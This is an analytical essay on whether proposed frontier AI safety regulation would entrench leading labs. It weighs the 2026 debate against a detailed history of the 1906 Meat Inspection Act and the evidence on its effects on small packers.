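# Whether frontier AI safety rules will entrench incumbent labs the way meatpacking rules did

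## The comparison and the terms it uses

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and proposed laws that place duties on the companies building the most capable AI models of their time, called frontier models. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. The rules address rare and severe harms, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. Critics say the rules would also protect the leading companies, and they point to other industries whose biggest firms asked for regulation and did well under it. Meatpacking is one of the older American examples. In 1906 Congress put the interstate meat trade under federal inspection. According to a widely repeated account, the large Chicago packers (Armour, Swift, Morris and a few others, called the "Beef Trust" by their critics) came to support the law and gained from it, while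 their smaller rivals suffered.

### The claim in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle, and governments would seek terms with authoritarian states. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, then asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. Two months earlier, *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026)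 had already described the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind converging on outside testing before release.

The replies came within days. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, said Amodei wanted to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Carney (2026), in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*, disputed the assumption that big business always wants to be left alone. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, cited George Stigler, the Chicago economist who won a Nobel Prize partly for work on how industries benefit from their own regulation, and argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs that new entrants often cannot. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, told the labs to stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form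 a cartel".

Some of the critics wanted regulation themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The suspicion persisted in December, when the labs again asked for limits and Political Wire, in *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), wondered whether they simply wanted to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

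Most of these writers used precedents other than meat, such as Coulter's airlines, taxis and cigarettes. But the federal government controlled airlines' routes and fares from 1938 to 1978, so it is not surprising that the established carriers were secure. The 1906 meat law is a better test of how a safety rule affects competition, because it was a safety rule and did not set prices or cap the number of packers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student Note in the Washington University Law Review, directly compares both of the 1906 food laws with a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

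### What the 1906 laws required, and what AI rules ask for

The Meat Inspection Act became law on 30 June 1906. Baker's *The Meat Inspection Act of 1906* records that it gave the US Department of Agriculture the power to inspect livestock before and after slaughter. Federal inspectors worked inside the plants, where they marked the meat they passed, condemned the rest, and enforced sanitary rules. With some exceptions, a firm selling meat across state lines now had to run an inspected establishment, meaning a slaughter or packing plant under this federal system. Taxpayers paid for the inspectors, but plants had to pay for any rebuilding the sanitary rules required.

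The Pure Food and Drug Act, which President Theodore Roosevelt signed the same day, worked differently. It banned makers from shipping adulterated or misbranded food and drugs across state lines, but it didn't require them to prove a product safe before selling it. The government had to find the offending goods on the market and then make its case in court. In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the law by ruling that it covered false statements about what a medicine contained, but not false claims that the medicine would cure a disease such as cancer.

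Frontier AI rules range between these two models. At the light end, a developer must publish a plan describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, and must report serious safety incidents. Anthropic supported transparency laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the essay, Amodei calls for much stricter rules, including compulsory testing by a qualified third party that covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Developers would also have to protect their model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run) and report safety incidents promptly.

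At the strictest end of the range, a public body can stop a release. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like the body that regulates American stockbrokers, with industry funding and federal oversight. It would start with voluntary reviews that could later become conditions of market access. Altman has proposed an international forum modelled on the atomic energy agency. The comparison with meat inspection fits this end of the range best, since an uninspected packer could lose access to the interstate market. A duty to publish a safety plan looks more like a labelling law, and a conclusion about one kind of rule does not automatically apply to the other.

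### Incumbents, challengers and capture

An incumbent lab is a company already developing and selling frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A challenger is a developer near the frontier, or trying to reach it, that is not yet an established leader. A challenger can be a startup with forty employees or a technology giant whose models lag a few months behind, and a cost that would put the startup out of business might be negligible for the giant. Critics who say "startups" often mean both kinds of firm.

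Regulatory capture means steering a rule or a regulator toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. People disagree about when the steering has to happen. The columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), describes it as happening after a law is passed, when a company that cannot repeal the law gains control of the people who enforce it. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, which in forty years never approved a new major carrier. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the term is wrong for AI, because an industry has no need to capture regulations when it is their "father". The definition above covers influence over both drafting and enforcement, but it also requires a loss to the public, which an industry's involvement in drafting does not establish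 by itself.

Interest groups ordinarily take part in policymaking. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) contrasts the textbook picture, in which policymakers weigh a policy's benefits and harms, with the practice, in which interest groups compete to shape it. He treats AI policy as a race between policymakers and the rise of a new interest group. On this view, delay has its own disadvantage, because the companies a legislature faces later will be bigger and better connected.

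Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a rule gives incumbents, making it harder for other companies to enter the market or catch up. This market effect is distinct from capture, which concerns politics, and either can occur without the other. For example, a legislature that never spoke to any company could still write a rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

### Three claims that travel together

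In the familiar version of the meatpacking story, the incumbents wanted the rule, the rule helped them, and it failed the public. Each of these claims needs different evidence. Letters, testimony and lobbying records are evidence of what the firms wanted. Market data can show whether they gained, and data on illness, accidents, prices and other outcomes can show whether the public lost.

They can easily differ. Suppose two large and eight small ferry companies serve an island, and the large ones carry 80 percent of the passengers. A new law requires every company to pay for a yearly hull inspection.

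- The large companies lobby for the law, hoping to sink the small ones. The small ones hire an inspector jointly and split the bill. Nobody closes, shares stay put, and drownings fall. The incumbents wanted the rule, and the other two claims are false.
- The large companies fight the law and lose. Five small companies cannot pay and close, and the large companies' share climbs to 92 percent. Drownings fall by half and fares barely move. Here the rule helped incumbents who never wanted it, and the public still came out ahead.
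- No company wants the law. The inspectors check the paint and ignore the hulls. All ten companies pay, nobody gains any passengers, and as many people drown as before. The rule failed the public and did nothing for the incumbents.

The second case is awkward for both camps. A safety rule can entrench the leading firms and also save lives. The argument is then about whether the added safety justified the entrenchment, or whether a better-designed rule could have achieved the same safety with less entrenchment.

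Commentary on AI often runs these claims together. When Amodei argued in 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Reason answered that if he got his way, Anthropic would face less competition, to the detriment of innovation, security and consumers. In one sentence, Reason went from what an incumbent asked for to what it would gain and what everyone else would lose. Coulter's tobacco example also leaves a gap. Philip Morris held about half of the American cigarette market and lobbied hard for the federal tobacco law of 2009, which restricted marketing that a newcomer might have used. Those facts are strong evidence of motive and some evidence of mechanism, but they don't show whether the law preserved the company's market share.

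Defenders of safety rules also confuse an industry's success with competition within it. Fortune (2026) answered Sacks's jibe that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI" by noting that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry with only two firms can also thrive.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) separates motive from effect. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, and also thinks that every one of the proposals would benefit Anthropic. If that is right, evidence that Amodei is sincere or cynical would not show whether the rules entrench anyone.

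Even the first claim, about wanting, is hard to establish, because firms choose among the options available to them. According to *Boiler Wrecks*, the largest packers at first opposed federal oversight. They supported it after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had damaged public trust in their meat, and on condition that taxpayers bore the cost. (For the law's effect on small packers, the Note relies on the historian Gabriel Kolko, who argued that reforms of this period served big business.) The packers seem to have preferred the law to a scandal with no end in sight. Erickson makes a comparable point about Anthropic, which asks for audits and, in Erickson's reading, stays silent about product liability. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company, while liability grows with the product's effects. A preference for audits over liability would reveal something about Anthropic's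 interests, but it would not show that Anthropic prefers audits to no rule at all.

### What would show entrenchment

A rule can help incumbents without entrenching them. If federal inspection persuaded frightened customers to go back to eating meat, every inspected packer, large or small, could sell more. The large packers' profits would rise, and their rivals would be no worse off. Higher profits are therefore weak evidence of entrenchment. Entry, exit, market share and prices are better evidence.

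Entry is the most direct measure of entrenchment but the hardest to observe, because companies that were never founded leave no record. Exits are easier to count, but firms also close in recessions or sell to larger firms for reasons unrelated to any rule, so the timing and stated causes matter. The leaders' market share can rise because of entrenchment, but equally because they built a better product. Prices can rise because every firm passes on the cost of following the rule, or because the surviving firms face less competition. In AI, the price of a given level of capability has tended to fall, so the equivalent of a price rise would be a slower fall.

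All four need a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. Suppose the five largest firms in an industry hold 60 percent of sales when a law takes effect and 70 percent five years later. If their share was already rising by 1.5 points a year and would have kept rising at that rate, the old trend accounts for 7.5 of the 10 points, and the law accounts for at most the remaining 2.5.

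An industry can become more concentrated after a law passes without the law being the cause. The 1996 Telecommunications Act was meant to increase competition, but Brookings recounts that in the thirty years since, broadcasting grew sharply more concentrated, much of the old AT&T was put back together, and local cable operators merged into a couple of national companies. Brookings attributes this to financial and technological forces that favored scale. Someone comparing only before and after would have blamed the Act for all of it. Even research that finds a large role for regulation leaves room for other causes. A column from the Cato Institute, which is hostile to new AI rules, cites an estimate by the researcher Singla that increased regulation explains 31 to 37 percent of the rise in market power among large US companies over recent decades. If that estimate is right, about two thirds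 of the rise came from something else.

It is also possible to overlook entrenchment. Erickson writes that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that the gap will close on its own unless Washington keeps it open. If so, even a gap that stayed at four months after a new law would be evidence of entrenchment. But someone would first have to show that the gap had been closing before the law, and that challengers had not stalled for lack of chips or money.

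The best evidence comes from comparing similar firms when a rule covers only some of them. For the 1906 law, that suggests comparing packers who shipped across state lines with those who sold only within one state, whom the federal law did not cover. For AI, it suggests watching developers just above and just below a coverage threshold, the level of computing power, revenue or spending at which duties begin. A cluster of companies stopping just short of the threshold would support the critics' claim that the rules entrench incumbents, while a challenger that crossed it, paid the costs and kept gaining on the leaders would be evidence against that claim.

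## What the large packers wanted from the 1906 meat law

The large packers were dealing with federal inspection a quarter-century before *The Jungle*, and their first concern was European buyers. Italy restricted American pork in 1879, France followed in 1881, and Germany had closed its market by 1883. Governments cited hog cholera and trichinosis, an infection people catch from parasites in undercooked pork. European packers and farmers also welcomed the loss of a cheap competitor. *Playing the Defense* (Newman 2024), a history of the packers' lobbying, reports that American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882.

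### A government stamp for exports

At first the Chicago packers were wary of asking for inspection because it could look like admitting that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they saw that they could present inspection as a government guarantee. In 1883 Philip Armour invited a federal scientist to examine hogs at his plant. The next year Emery Storrs, who lobbied for the packers, proposed a voluntary inspection system for exports, which the packers were at that point willing to pay for. Congress instead set up the Bureau of Animal Industry, a branch of the Department of Agriculture that fought livestock disease. The packers had lobbied against the bureau, calling the veterinarians behind it "unscrupulous office-seekers".

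In 1890 the large packers again wanted inspection on their own terms. A Senate export bill would have put inspectors at the ports and required pork to spend sixty days in salt. Armour & Co. sent a former Illinois state senator, William J. Campbell, to get the bill changed. Under the version that Congress passed in August, inspectors could work in the Chicago plants, and salted meat needed inspection only if the importing country demanded it. Germany and other countries kept their import bans because the law did not provide for inspection at slaughter. In March 1891 Congress passed a stronger act that made inspection compulsory for exports but still let uninspected meat cross state lines. Philip Armour told the Chicago Tribune that his firm had "no objection".

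*The Triumph of Conservatism* (Kolko, 1963) credits the 1891 act to pressure from the big packers, and the evidence on exports supports this. Taxpayers paid for the inspectors, and by the end of 1892 Germany, France, Italy and several other countries had lifted their bans on American pork. But when an inspector condemned a diseased animal, the packer who had bought it took the loss, while a small uninspected rival could slaughter a similar animal and sell the meat. The large packers secretly sold some condemned meat in the United States until Congress set penalties for that in 1895. By 1904, according to Kolko, federal inspectors covered 73 percent of the big packers' slaughter. Inspection mostly missed their smaller competitors, and the big packers pressed the bureau to keep condemned livestock out of those plants.

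### Inspection as a weapon against Chicago

Others besides the packers saw a use for inspection. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces both the 1891 inspection act and the 1890 Sherman Antitrust Act to fear of the packers' market power. Refrigerated railcars let the Chicago firms slaughter cattle centrally and ship only the dressed carcasses, which was cheaper than shipping live animals. Local slaughterhouses were losing their trade, and farmers worried about selling their cattle to a handful of large buyers.

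On this reading, the health scare was partly a way to keep out competitors. In the clearest example, Newman reports that local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures in 1889 to require live inspection for meat from other states. Beef slaughtered in Chicago could not pass a live inspection elsewhere, so the rule would have shut it out however clean it was. Armour & Co. fought the rule in court. Libecap also writes, in a passage quoted in the libertarian Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, that there was "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at the time.

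Libecap's account fits the state bills better than the federal act, which the packers helped to shape and then praised. Still, both sides could want inspection, the butchers hoping it would keep Chicago beef out of their towns and the packers hoping it would get American pork into Germany. Libecap was also writing about 1891, when by his account the cattle owners feared the packers. By 1906 the two groups were working together.

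### From *The Jungle* to the Senate bill

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out in February 1906, when the packers were already unpopular. Five companies and seventeen of their officers were under indictment for antitrust violations. The novel sold 25,000 copies in about six weeks, and meat sales fell. *The Square Deal in Action* (Braeman, 1964) gives the fullest account of what followed the novel's publication.

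The Department of Agriculture sent experts to Chicago, who called Sinclair's charges grossly exaggerated but found serious gaps in the law. Inspectors had no authority over meat once they had passed the carcass, so the government label on a can meant only that the animal had looked healthy at slaughter. Roosevelt did not want to rely on a department that was investigating itself, so he sent the labor commissioner, Charles Neill, and a New York social worker, James Reynolds. They reported filthy floors and tables, workers spitting where meat lay, and old cans reheated and relabelled for sale. Both teams still recommended much the same thing: inspection at every stage of production, federal sanitary rules, and a ban on shipping uninspected meat between states.

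The packers' first response is good evidence of what they wanted, because they made it in private. One of their representatives asked Neill to hold back his report, promising to carry out any reasonable recommendation within thirty days. Neill could then inspect again and publish the second report instead. When he refused, Louis Swift took a similar promise to Roosevelt, who told him that voluntary repairs would not be enough. Both men were trying to avoid publicity, and neither was asking for a law.

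Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana introduced his bill on 21 May. It required inspection of all meat sold across state lines, including canned and processed products. It also required dates on cans, banned dyes and harmful chemicals, and let the Secretary of Agriculture set sanitary rules. If a packer appealed an inspector's decision, the Secretary's ruling would be final. The packers would pay for the inspections through a fee on each animal.

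The Senate passed the bill four days later without a dissenting vote. Kolko finds the lopsided votes in Congress hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful packers opposed the law. Braeman has a simpler explanation for the Senate vote. Roosevelt was threatening to publish the Neill-Reynolds report, and a spokesman for the livestock trade telephoned the packers for instructions. In what Braeman calls a momentary panic, the packers agreed not to resist.

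Two of the large packers' allies on the House Committee on Agriculture, its chairman James Wadsworth and the Chicago congressman William Lorimer, rewrote the 1906 meat inspection bill to suit them. Their draft paid for inspection with public money instead of a fee, allowed preservatives in amounts that were not harmful to health, and let packers challenge the Department of Agriculture's rulings in federal court. It also removed the inspection and dating of canned meat and the ban on shipping uninspected meat between states.

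That last change counts against the view that the packers mainly wanted to burden their small rivals, because their own allies removed the ban that would have forced those rivals into the system. Wadsworth and Lorimer restored the clause in June, after conferring with Swift and another packing executive at a Washington hotel, but Braeman describes this as a gesture toward the White House. The two congressmen may have dropped the clause without instructions from the Chicago packers. Neither Kolko nor Newman discusses the omission.

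### Thomas Wilson's testimony

Roosevelt carried out his threat on 4 June. His message to Congress, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Roosevelt, 1906), enclosed the report and urged the House to adopt Beveridge's provisions. Two days later the committee began hearing witnesses. Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Nelson Morris & Company, spoke for the large packers.

Wilson had "no objection" to the government appointing as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He said good inspection was to the packers' advantage. He also complained that firms outside the system had "a tremendous advantage" in selling their meat because they lost nothing to condemnations and had no expense for inspection.

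Wilson's complaint is the strongest evidence that the packers wanted the law to reach their competitors, because he made it before the law passed and gave a commercial reason. But it is evidence of a fairly limited wish. A firm that loses money on condemned cattle has an obvious grievance against one that does not, and may simply want the same rule for both. Raising rivals' costs means gaining from a rule because it burdens competitors more heavily than oneself. Wilson may have expected inspection to do that, but his complaint doesn't show that he did.

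Wilson was at least as worried about who would be in charge. He asked the committee to save the packers from a bill that would put their business in the hands of "theorists, chemists, sociologists, etc." According to extracts in the Cry Wolf Project, an online collection of business objections to regulation, he accepted that plants should be clean but did not want the Secretary of Agriculture to decide what clean meant. The Secretary might call in outsiders whose qualifications the packers doubted. Wilson also warned that federal building rules could conflict with state laws, city codes and insurers' requirements.

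### Who should pay

The longest-running dispute was over money. Beveridge wanted a fee on each animal because he expected public anger to fade, after which Congress could quietly underfund inspection. It had done so under the 1891 act, when the department turned away plants that asked for inspection. Revenue from a fee would grow automatically with the industry. Roosevelt wavered for a few days, then sided with Beveridge. The packers replied that condemned animals already cost them enough. The president of the National Packing Company put the loss at a million dollars a year.

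Cattle owners suspected that they would end up paying the inspection fee, even if the law charged it to the packers. The Sunday Oregonian's *Written by Woman* (1906) reports the testimony of Samuel Cowan, a lawyer for the Texas cattle raisers. Cowan said that ranchers had to sell their animals once the animals were ready for market, so the packers could deduct the fee from the price they offered. He said ranchers and packers therefore had identical interests on this question.

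Inspection was cheap, at eight cents a head according to Roosevelt's message. The manager of a large Colorado ranch expected the scandal to lower cattle prices by a dollar per hundred pounds by the fall. On a thousand-pound steer that would be ten dollars, or 125 times the fee. This difference helps explain why Cowan, after saying his clients did not want to pay, added that they would rather pay than go without the law. A witness for the Colorado stockmen said they would "pay any cost" if it ended the trouble.

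In the Senate, Beveridge asked why the packers fought the fee so bitterly if they could pass it on so easily. Perhaps they were less sure of that than their allies claimed. Their opposition shows that they disliked paying the fee, but it is poor evidence of a plan to hurt small firms. A charge of eight cents an animal grows with output, unlike a fixed compliance cost, so a small packer would have paid the same per carcass as Armour and far less in total.

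On 14 June the House committee approved a version with $1 million a year of public money and a broad right of appeal to the courts. Roosevelt was furious, above all about the appeals, which he thought would let any judge the packers chose overrule the department's experts on whether a plant was dirty. Speaker Joseph Cannon did not want an open fight with a president of his own party, and within days the two sides reached a bargain. Taxpayers would pay, but the appropriation rose to $3 million a year and became permanent. The bargain removed both the broad appeal clause and Beveridge's words making the Secretary's decision final, and it did not require dates on the cans. The Senate held out for fees and dates until 29 June, then gave way, and Roosevelt signed the bill the next day.

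The packers won on the fee and the dates but lost on the sanitary rules and on federal inspection of canned and processed meat. Congress left the wording on appeals vague, but in 1919 the Supreme Court settled the issue largely as Roosevelt had wanted, deferring to the Secretary of Agriculture on questions of fact.

### Kolko's quotations by date

Kolko argues that the packers were "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mainly affected their small competitors. Much of his case rests on statements by the packers and their allies. The table lists the main statements and what each speaker was discussing. The July statement comes from Newman and the rest from Kolko.

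| Date in 1906 | Statement | What was at issue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | J. Ogden Armour writes that inspection "puts the stamp of legitimacy and honesty" on a packer's product | The existing system under the 1891 act, ten weeks before Beveridge's bill |
| June hearings | Thomas Wilson says the packers "have always been in favor of the extension of the inspection" | The Senate bill, several parts of which he had come to oppose |
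| Mid-June | Wadsworth tells Roosevelt that the packers "insisted" on "a rigid inspection law" | Wadsworth's own substitute, which Roosevelt had just attacked |
| Early July | Armour & Co. promises the law "heartier support" than anyone else will give it | The amended law, after Roosevelt signed it |
| Late August | Packers greet the promise of "rigid and severe inspection" with "loud applause" | The amended law, at a meeting about how to comply |

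Swift's advertisements calling it "a wise law" also refer to the finished act. Kolko quotes George Perkins, a partner of the banker J. P. Morgan, who wrote to Morgan that the law would be a great advantage once it "gets into operation". Kolko places the letter just after the signing, and its wording suggests that the law had passed or was about to. And because Perkins was a financier, his letter is evidence of how Wall Street saw the result.

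None of the praise from before the law passed endorsed Beveridge's bill. Armour was defending a system that already certified his meat at public expense, though he did say that his firm should take no meat from a small packer without federal inspection, which does suggest interest in wider coverage. Wilson's line comes from the same opening statement as his attack on theorists and sociologists, and Braeman criticises Kolko for quoting one without the other. Wadsworth was defending himself against the charge of working for the packers. The unqualified enthusiasm came later, when the fee and the can dates were gone and the firms had frightened customers to win back. A company has good reason to praise a law it must obey anyway, particularly one that puts a government stamp on its product. Similarly, an AI lab that welcomes regulation in general while a particular bill is pending may not be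 endorsing that bill.

Kolko acknowledges that the packers objected to the fee and the dates, but he wrongly treats these as their only objections. He leaves out the fight over court review, which Braeman considers the central issue.

He also argues that the packers feared new competition, citing a 52 percent rise in the number of firms between 1899 and 1909. Because that period ends three years after the law passed, the figure is only rough evidence of what the packers feared in the spring of 1906.

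### Reform, protection or defence

Kolko wrote from the left and thought the reforms of the period had headed off more radical change in the states. Free-market writers later adopted his account. Rothbard uses it in *The Meat-Packing Myth* to argue that inspection created a cartel. The Mises Institute, which campaigns against "statism", published the essay. According to a footnote, the whole section is based on Kolko, so it should not count as independent evidence. It also introduces errors. Rothbard misreports Kolko's figure of 73 percent of the big packers' slaughter as 73 percent of all the beef killed in the United States. He also describes the packers as "enthusiastically in favor" of Beveridge's bill, although according to an editor's note on the same page, the original version disturbed them.

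Newman is also a fellow of the Mises Institute and agrees with Kolko that the large packers gained from the law at the expense of small firms and consumers, which makes his disagreement about motive more telling. He rejects Kolko's view that the packers set out to get a government-backed cartel. In his account, other people proposed the regulation, and the packers saw it as a threat and worked to change it into something they could accept and profit from. This fits Swift's appeal to Roosevelt and the private offers to Neill, which are hard to explain if the packers had been seeking the law all along. But Newman isn't consistent. In his conclusion he writes that the packers supported the sanitary rules "as a way of monopolizing the industry", which is close to the view he had rejected.

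Newman's politics show more in his treatment of the reformers. He portrays nearly all of them as seeking jobs, fame or power. He accuses Mary McDowell, a Chicago settlement worker, of lying about when she had last visited the plants. She had written to Reynolds about their hurried clean-up. Her Sunday Oregonian interview that June is more mixed. She said she had told Reynolds that one of Armour's workrooms was a model of its kind, and she credited the packers with making some improvements two years earlier, but she said most had come only after the investigation.

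The older view is that the law was a public-interest reform, won against the industry's resistance. Newman lists Braeman among its supporters, along with James Harvey Young's 1989 history of the pure food movement and Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode's *Arresting Contagion*, a 2015 book on animal disease. These writers have sympathies too. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, describe Olmstead and Rhode's book as "unabashedly upbeat" about regulation. Braeman wrote his doctoral dissertation on Beveridge and relies heavily on Beveridge's and Roosevelt's letters, and both men had reason to call the result a victory. But the successive drafts of the law support his account independently of the letters. They show what the packers' allies tried to remove, and Roosevelt got much of it put back.

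Roosevelt's threat to release the report helped in the Senate but failed in the House, partly because Sinclair had already leaked the findings to the New York Times. After Roosevelt published the report, he still needed almost four weeks of bargaining to get a law. Popular accounts oversimplify this. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act*, for example, says the threat was "devastatingly effective" in moving Congress.

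Braeman and Newman both describe packers who opposed the Senate bill and then got its costs moved to the taxpayer, but they disagree about how much that was worth. Braeman regards the fee and the dates as minor concessions that Roosevelt made to keep control of inspection. Newman thinks the packers' main gain was free inspection combined with compulsory coverage of smaller firms. Whether he is right depends on what the law then did to those firms. The evidence on motive favours Newman's main account over Kolko's. The packers wanted the government's stamp but did not want to pay for it or take orders from the people who applied it. They were pleased to see their small rivals brought under the same rules, but they had not started the fight to get that, and in May they would have settled for no new law.

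## What the meat law did to small packers and to safety

Newman argues that the 1906 law gave the large packers several advantages over small ones. The government could refuse to send an inspector to a small firm. Small packers had to rebuild their plants, while the Chicago firms' more advanced plants needed fewer changes. Small packers also began to lose money on condemned animals, as the large ones had since the 1890s. Inspected meat carried a federal stamp that shoppers trusted.

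Much of the evidence for this comes from one weekly trade magazine, the National Provisioner. Writing for the magazine's 125th anniversary, Salvage (2016) quotes its early description of itself as a journal "in the interest of packers", butchers and livestock dealers. The magazine served small packers as well as large ones, so it had no obvious reason to side with Armour, though it did have good reason to publish complaints about inspectors.

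### Who got an inspector

In September 1906 the National Provisioner, which Newman quotes, reported that the Department of Agriculture was stopping the interstate business of firms too small to "warrant the expense of an inspector". The magazine said the department had "the power to ruin these smaller concerns". Newman also cites Olmstead and Rhode, who are friendly to regulation, so the department probably did refuse some firms. But the magazine published this about three weeks before the shipping rules took effect on 1 October, and Newman doesn't say how many firms were refused.

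Official figures show that inspection spread quickly to small plants. In the year to June 1906, just before the law, the government inspected 163 establishments in 58 cities and towns. The next year it inspected 708 in 186, according to Farrington (1908), in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*. Farrington was assistant chief of the Bureau of Animal Industry, which ran the inspections. Farrington wanted more inspection but had little reason to invent a count of plants. By 1908 the bureau's count had reached 787.

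Most of the newcomers must have been small. The number of inspected establishments grew almost fivefold between 1906 and 1908, but the number of animals slaughtered in them grew by only 26 percent, from 42.9 million to 54 million. The original 163 plants had averaged about 263,000 animals a year. If they kept that up, the 624 additional ones averaged fewer than 18,000. (Some of these killed no animals at all, because they only processed meat.)

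The department also had enough money at first. Farrington reports that it spent only $2.16 million of its $3 million in the first year. At the average cost per plant, the rest would have paid for inspection at about 275 more plants. Trained veterinarians may have been harder to find than money. Still, the department added more than 500 plants in a year, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to reserve inspection for the big packers.

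### Building costs, condemned meat and the stamp

The evidence on building costs is better. In 1910 George McCarthy, whom Newman describes as a meatpacker, testified that the law forced "the smaller class of packer" to spend money on reconstruction. Packers also needed separate machines for jobs that one machine had done before, and separate facilities for products such as pure lard and lard mixed with other fats. Costs like these are higher per pound sold for a small plant. McCarthy had a stake in the matter, but the bureau's experience supports the general point, since its inspectors found some buildings that could never meet the standards it eventually wanted.

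The bureau softened this cost by giving packers time. According to Farrington, the bureau could begin inspecting a plant once the owner had made the required alterations or given "positive assurances" of making them. This let some firms keep shipping while they rebuilt. The bureau later ordered packers to separate the rooms for edible and inedible products, which required extensive construction in many plants. Some owners complained that the bureau asked for changes too often.

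It is harder to assess whether inspectors condemned too much meat. In 1908 small packers told the Journal of Commerce that inspectors were trying to meet quotas, wasting an "immense amount" of meat and condemning cheaper grades that some customers preferred. A panel of outside doctors and veterinarians found that the department could loosen several of its rules "without any danger to the health of the consumer". Newman treats this as an admission that the rules were too strict. But the panel had approved most of them, and the bureau quoted the same remark as proof that the rules gave the public ample protection.

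Condemnation was too rare to ruin a typical packer. In the last year under the old law, inspectors condemned about one animal in 220. *Millions of Pounds of Meat Condemned*, a newspaper summary of the new law's first seven years, reports that inspectors rejected 148 million of the 44 billion pounds of meat and meat products they re-examined, or about one pound in 300. A packer who specialized in worn-out dairy cows would have lost a far larger share than these averages. But condemnation losses, unlike the cost of a new wall, rise roughly with the number of animals a firm handles, so they do not automatically favor the largest firms.

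The stamp was valuable. Farrington quotes Alice Lakey of the National Consumers' League, who said in 1907 that shoppers were paying more for stamped meat and that many refused any other kind. Lakey was campaigning for state inspection, which would give local meat a similar label. But the stamp didn't help the large packers against other inspected firms. Under the 1891 law, the large packers had received most of the benefit, and Newman reports that it let them charge an extra eighth to a quarter of a cent. After 1906, hundreds of small plants could put the same words, "U. S. Inspected and Passed", on their meat.

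By Newman's figures, meat exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, despite the broader inspection system. He blames *The Jungle*, but it seems unlikely that a novel would depress sales for eight years.

### From 923 packers to 300

Newman says the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. He cites several sources for the paragraph, but these numbers most likely come from the National Provisioner of 26 March 1910. He cites the same page, from an article headed "Meat Packers on Witness Stand", for McCarthy's complaint about rebuilding. The witnesses were probably testifying at the hearings of the Senate Select Committee on Wages and Prices of Commodities, which ran from February to June 1910 and were published that year as *Investigation relative to wages and prices of commodities*.

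Packers had an incentive to blame the law at the time, because consumers were boycotting meat over its price and a federal grand jury in Chicago had spent eight weeks investigating the large firms. On 21 March, the grand jury indicted the National Packing Company and ten subsidiaries. The Morning Oregonian's *Packers Indicted as Foes of Trade* (1910) reported an allegation that they had bought control of smaller companies, which National Packing denied.

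The official counts are hard to reconcile with the testimony:

| Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1,367 | All slaughtering and packing establishments |
| 1899 | 1,080 | All slaughtering and packing establishments |
| 1906 | 163 | Federally inspected establishments, before the new law |
| 1906 | 923 | Interstate packers, in Newman's account |
| 1907 | 708 | Federally inspected establishments |
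| 1908 | 787 | Federally inspected establishments |
| 1909 | about 1,640 | All slaughtering and packing establishments |
| 1910 | 300 | Interstate packers, in Newman's account |
| 1913 | at least 700 | Federally inspected slaughterhouses |
| 1923 | 867 | Federally inspected establishments |

Only 163 plants were inspected before the law, so the figure of 923 cannot refer to inspected plants. It might be an estimate of every firm that had shipped meat between states, inspected or not. The 300 could then be the companies still in that trade in 1910, some of which owned several plants. But if 300 companies owned roughly 800 inspected plants, they averaged more than two and a half each, which is possible but fits poorly with the arrival of so many small plants after 1906. The two figures may count different things.

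Even if both figures are right, they don't show that 623 firms closed. A packer could stop shipping across state lines and keep selling within its own state, or sell itself to a larger company. If the grand jury's allegation was true, some of the fall came from large packers buying smaller ones.

The number of establishments in the whole industry rose. Newman gives counts for 1879, 1889 and 1899, but not for 1909, when Kolko's 52 percent rise implies there were about 1,640. Many of these sold only within one state, so the total could have risen while interstate packers disappeared. Some of the growth also probably came before 1906. But there were over 500 more establishments at the end of the decade than at the start, which makes it difficult to believe that the law devastated small packers generally.

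The drop from 923 to 300 is therefore poor evidence of how many firms the law put out of business. Showing how many closed, merged or retreated to local trade would require tracking named firms from 1906 to 1910.

### Three to five cents a pound

Newman also reports an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, or about a quarter of the total price. The estimate probably comes from the same issue of the National Provisioner.

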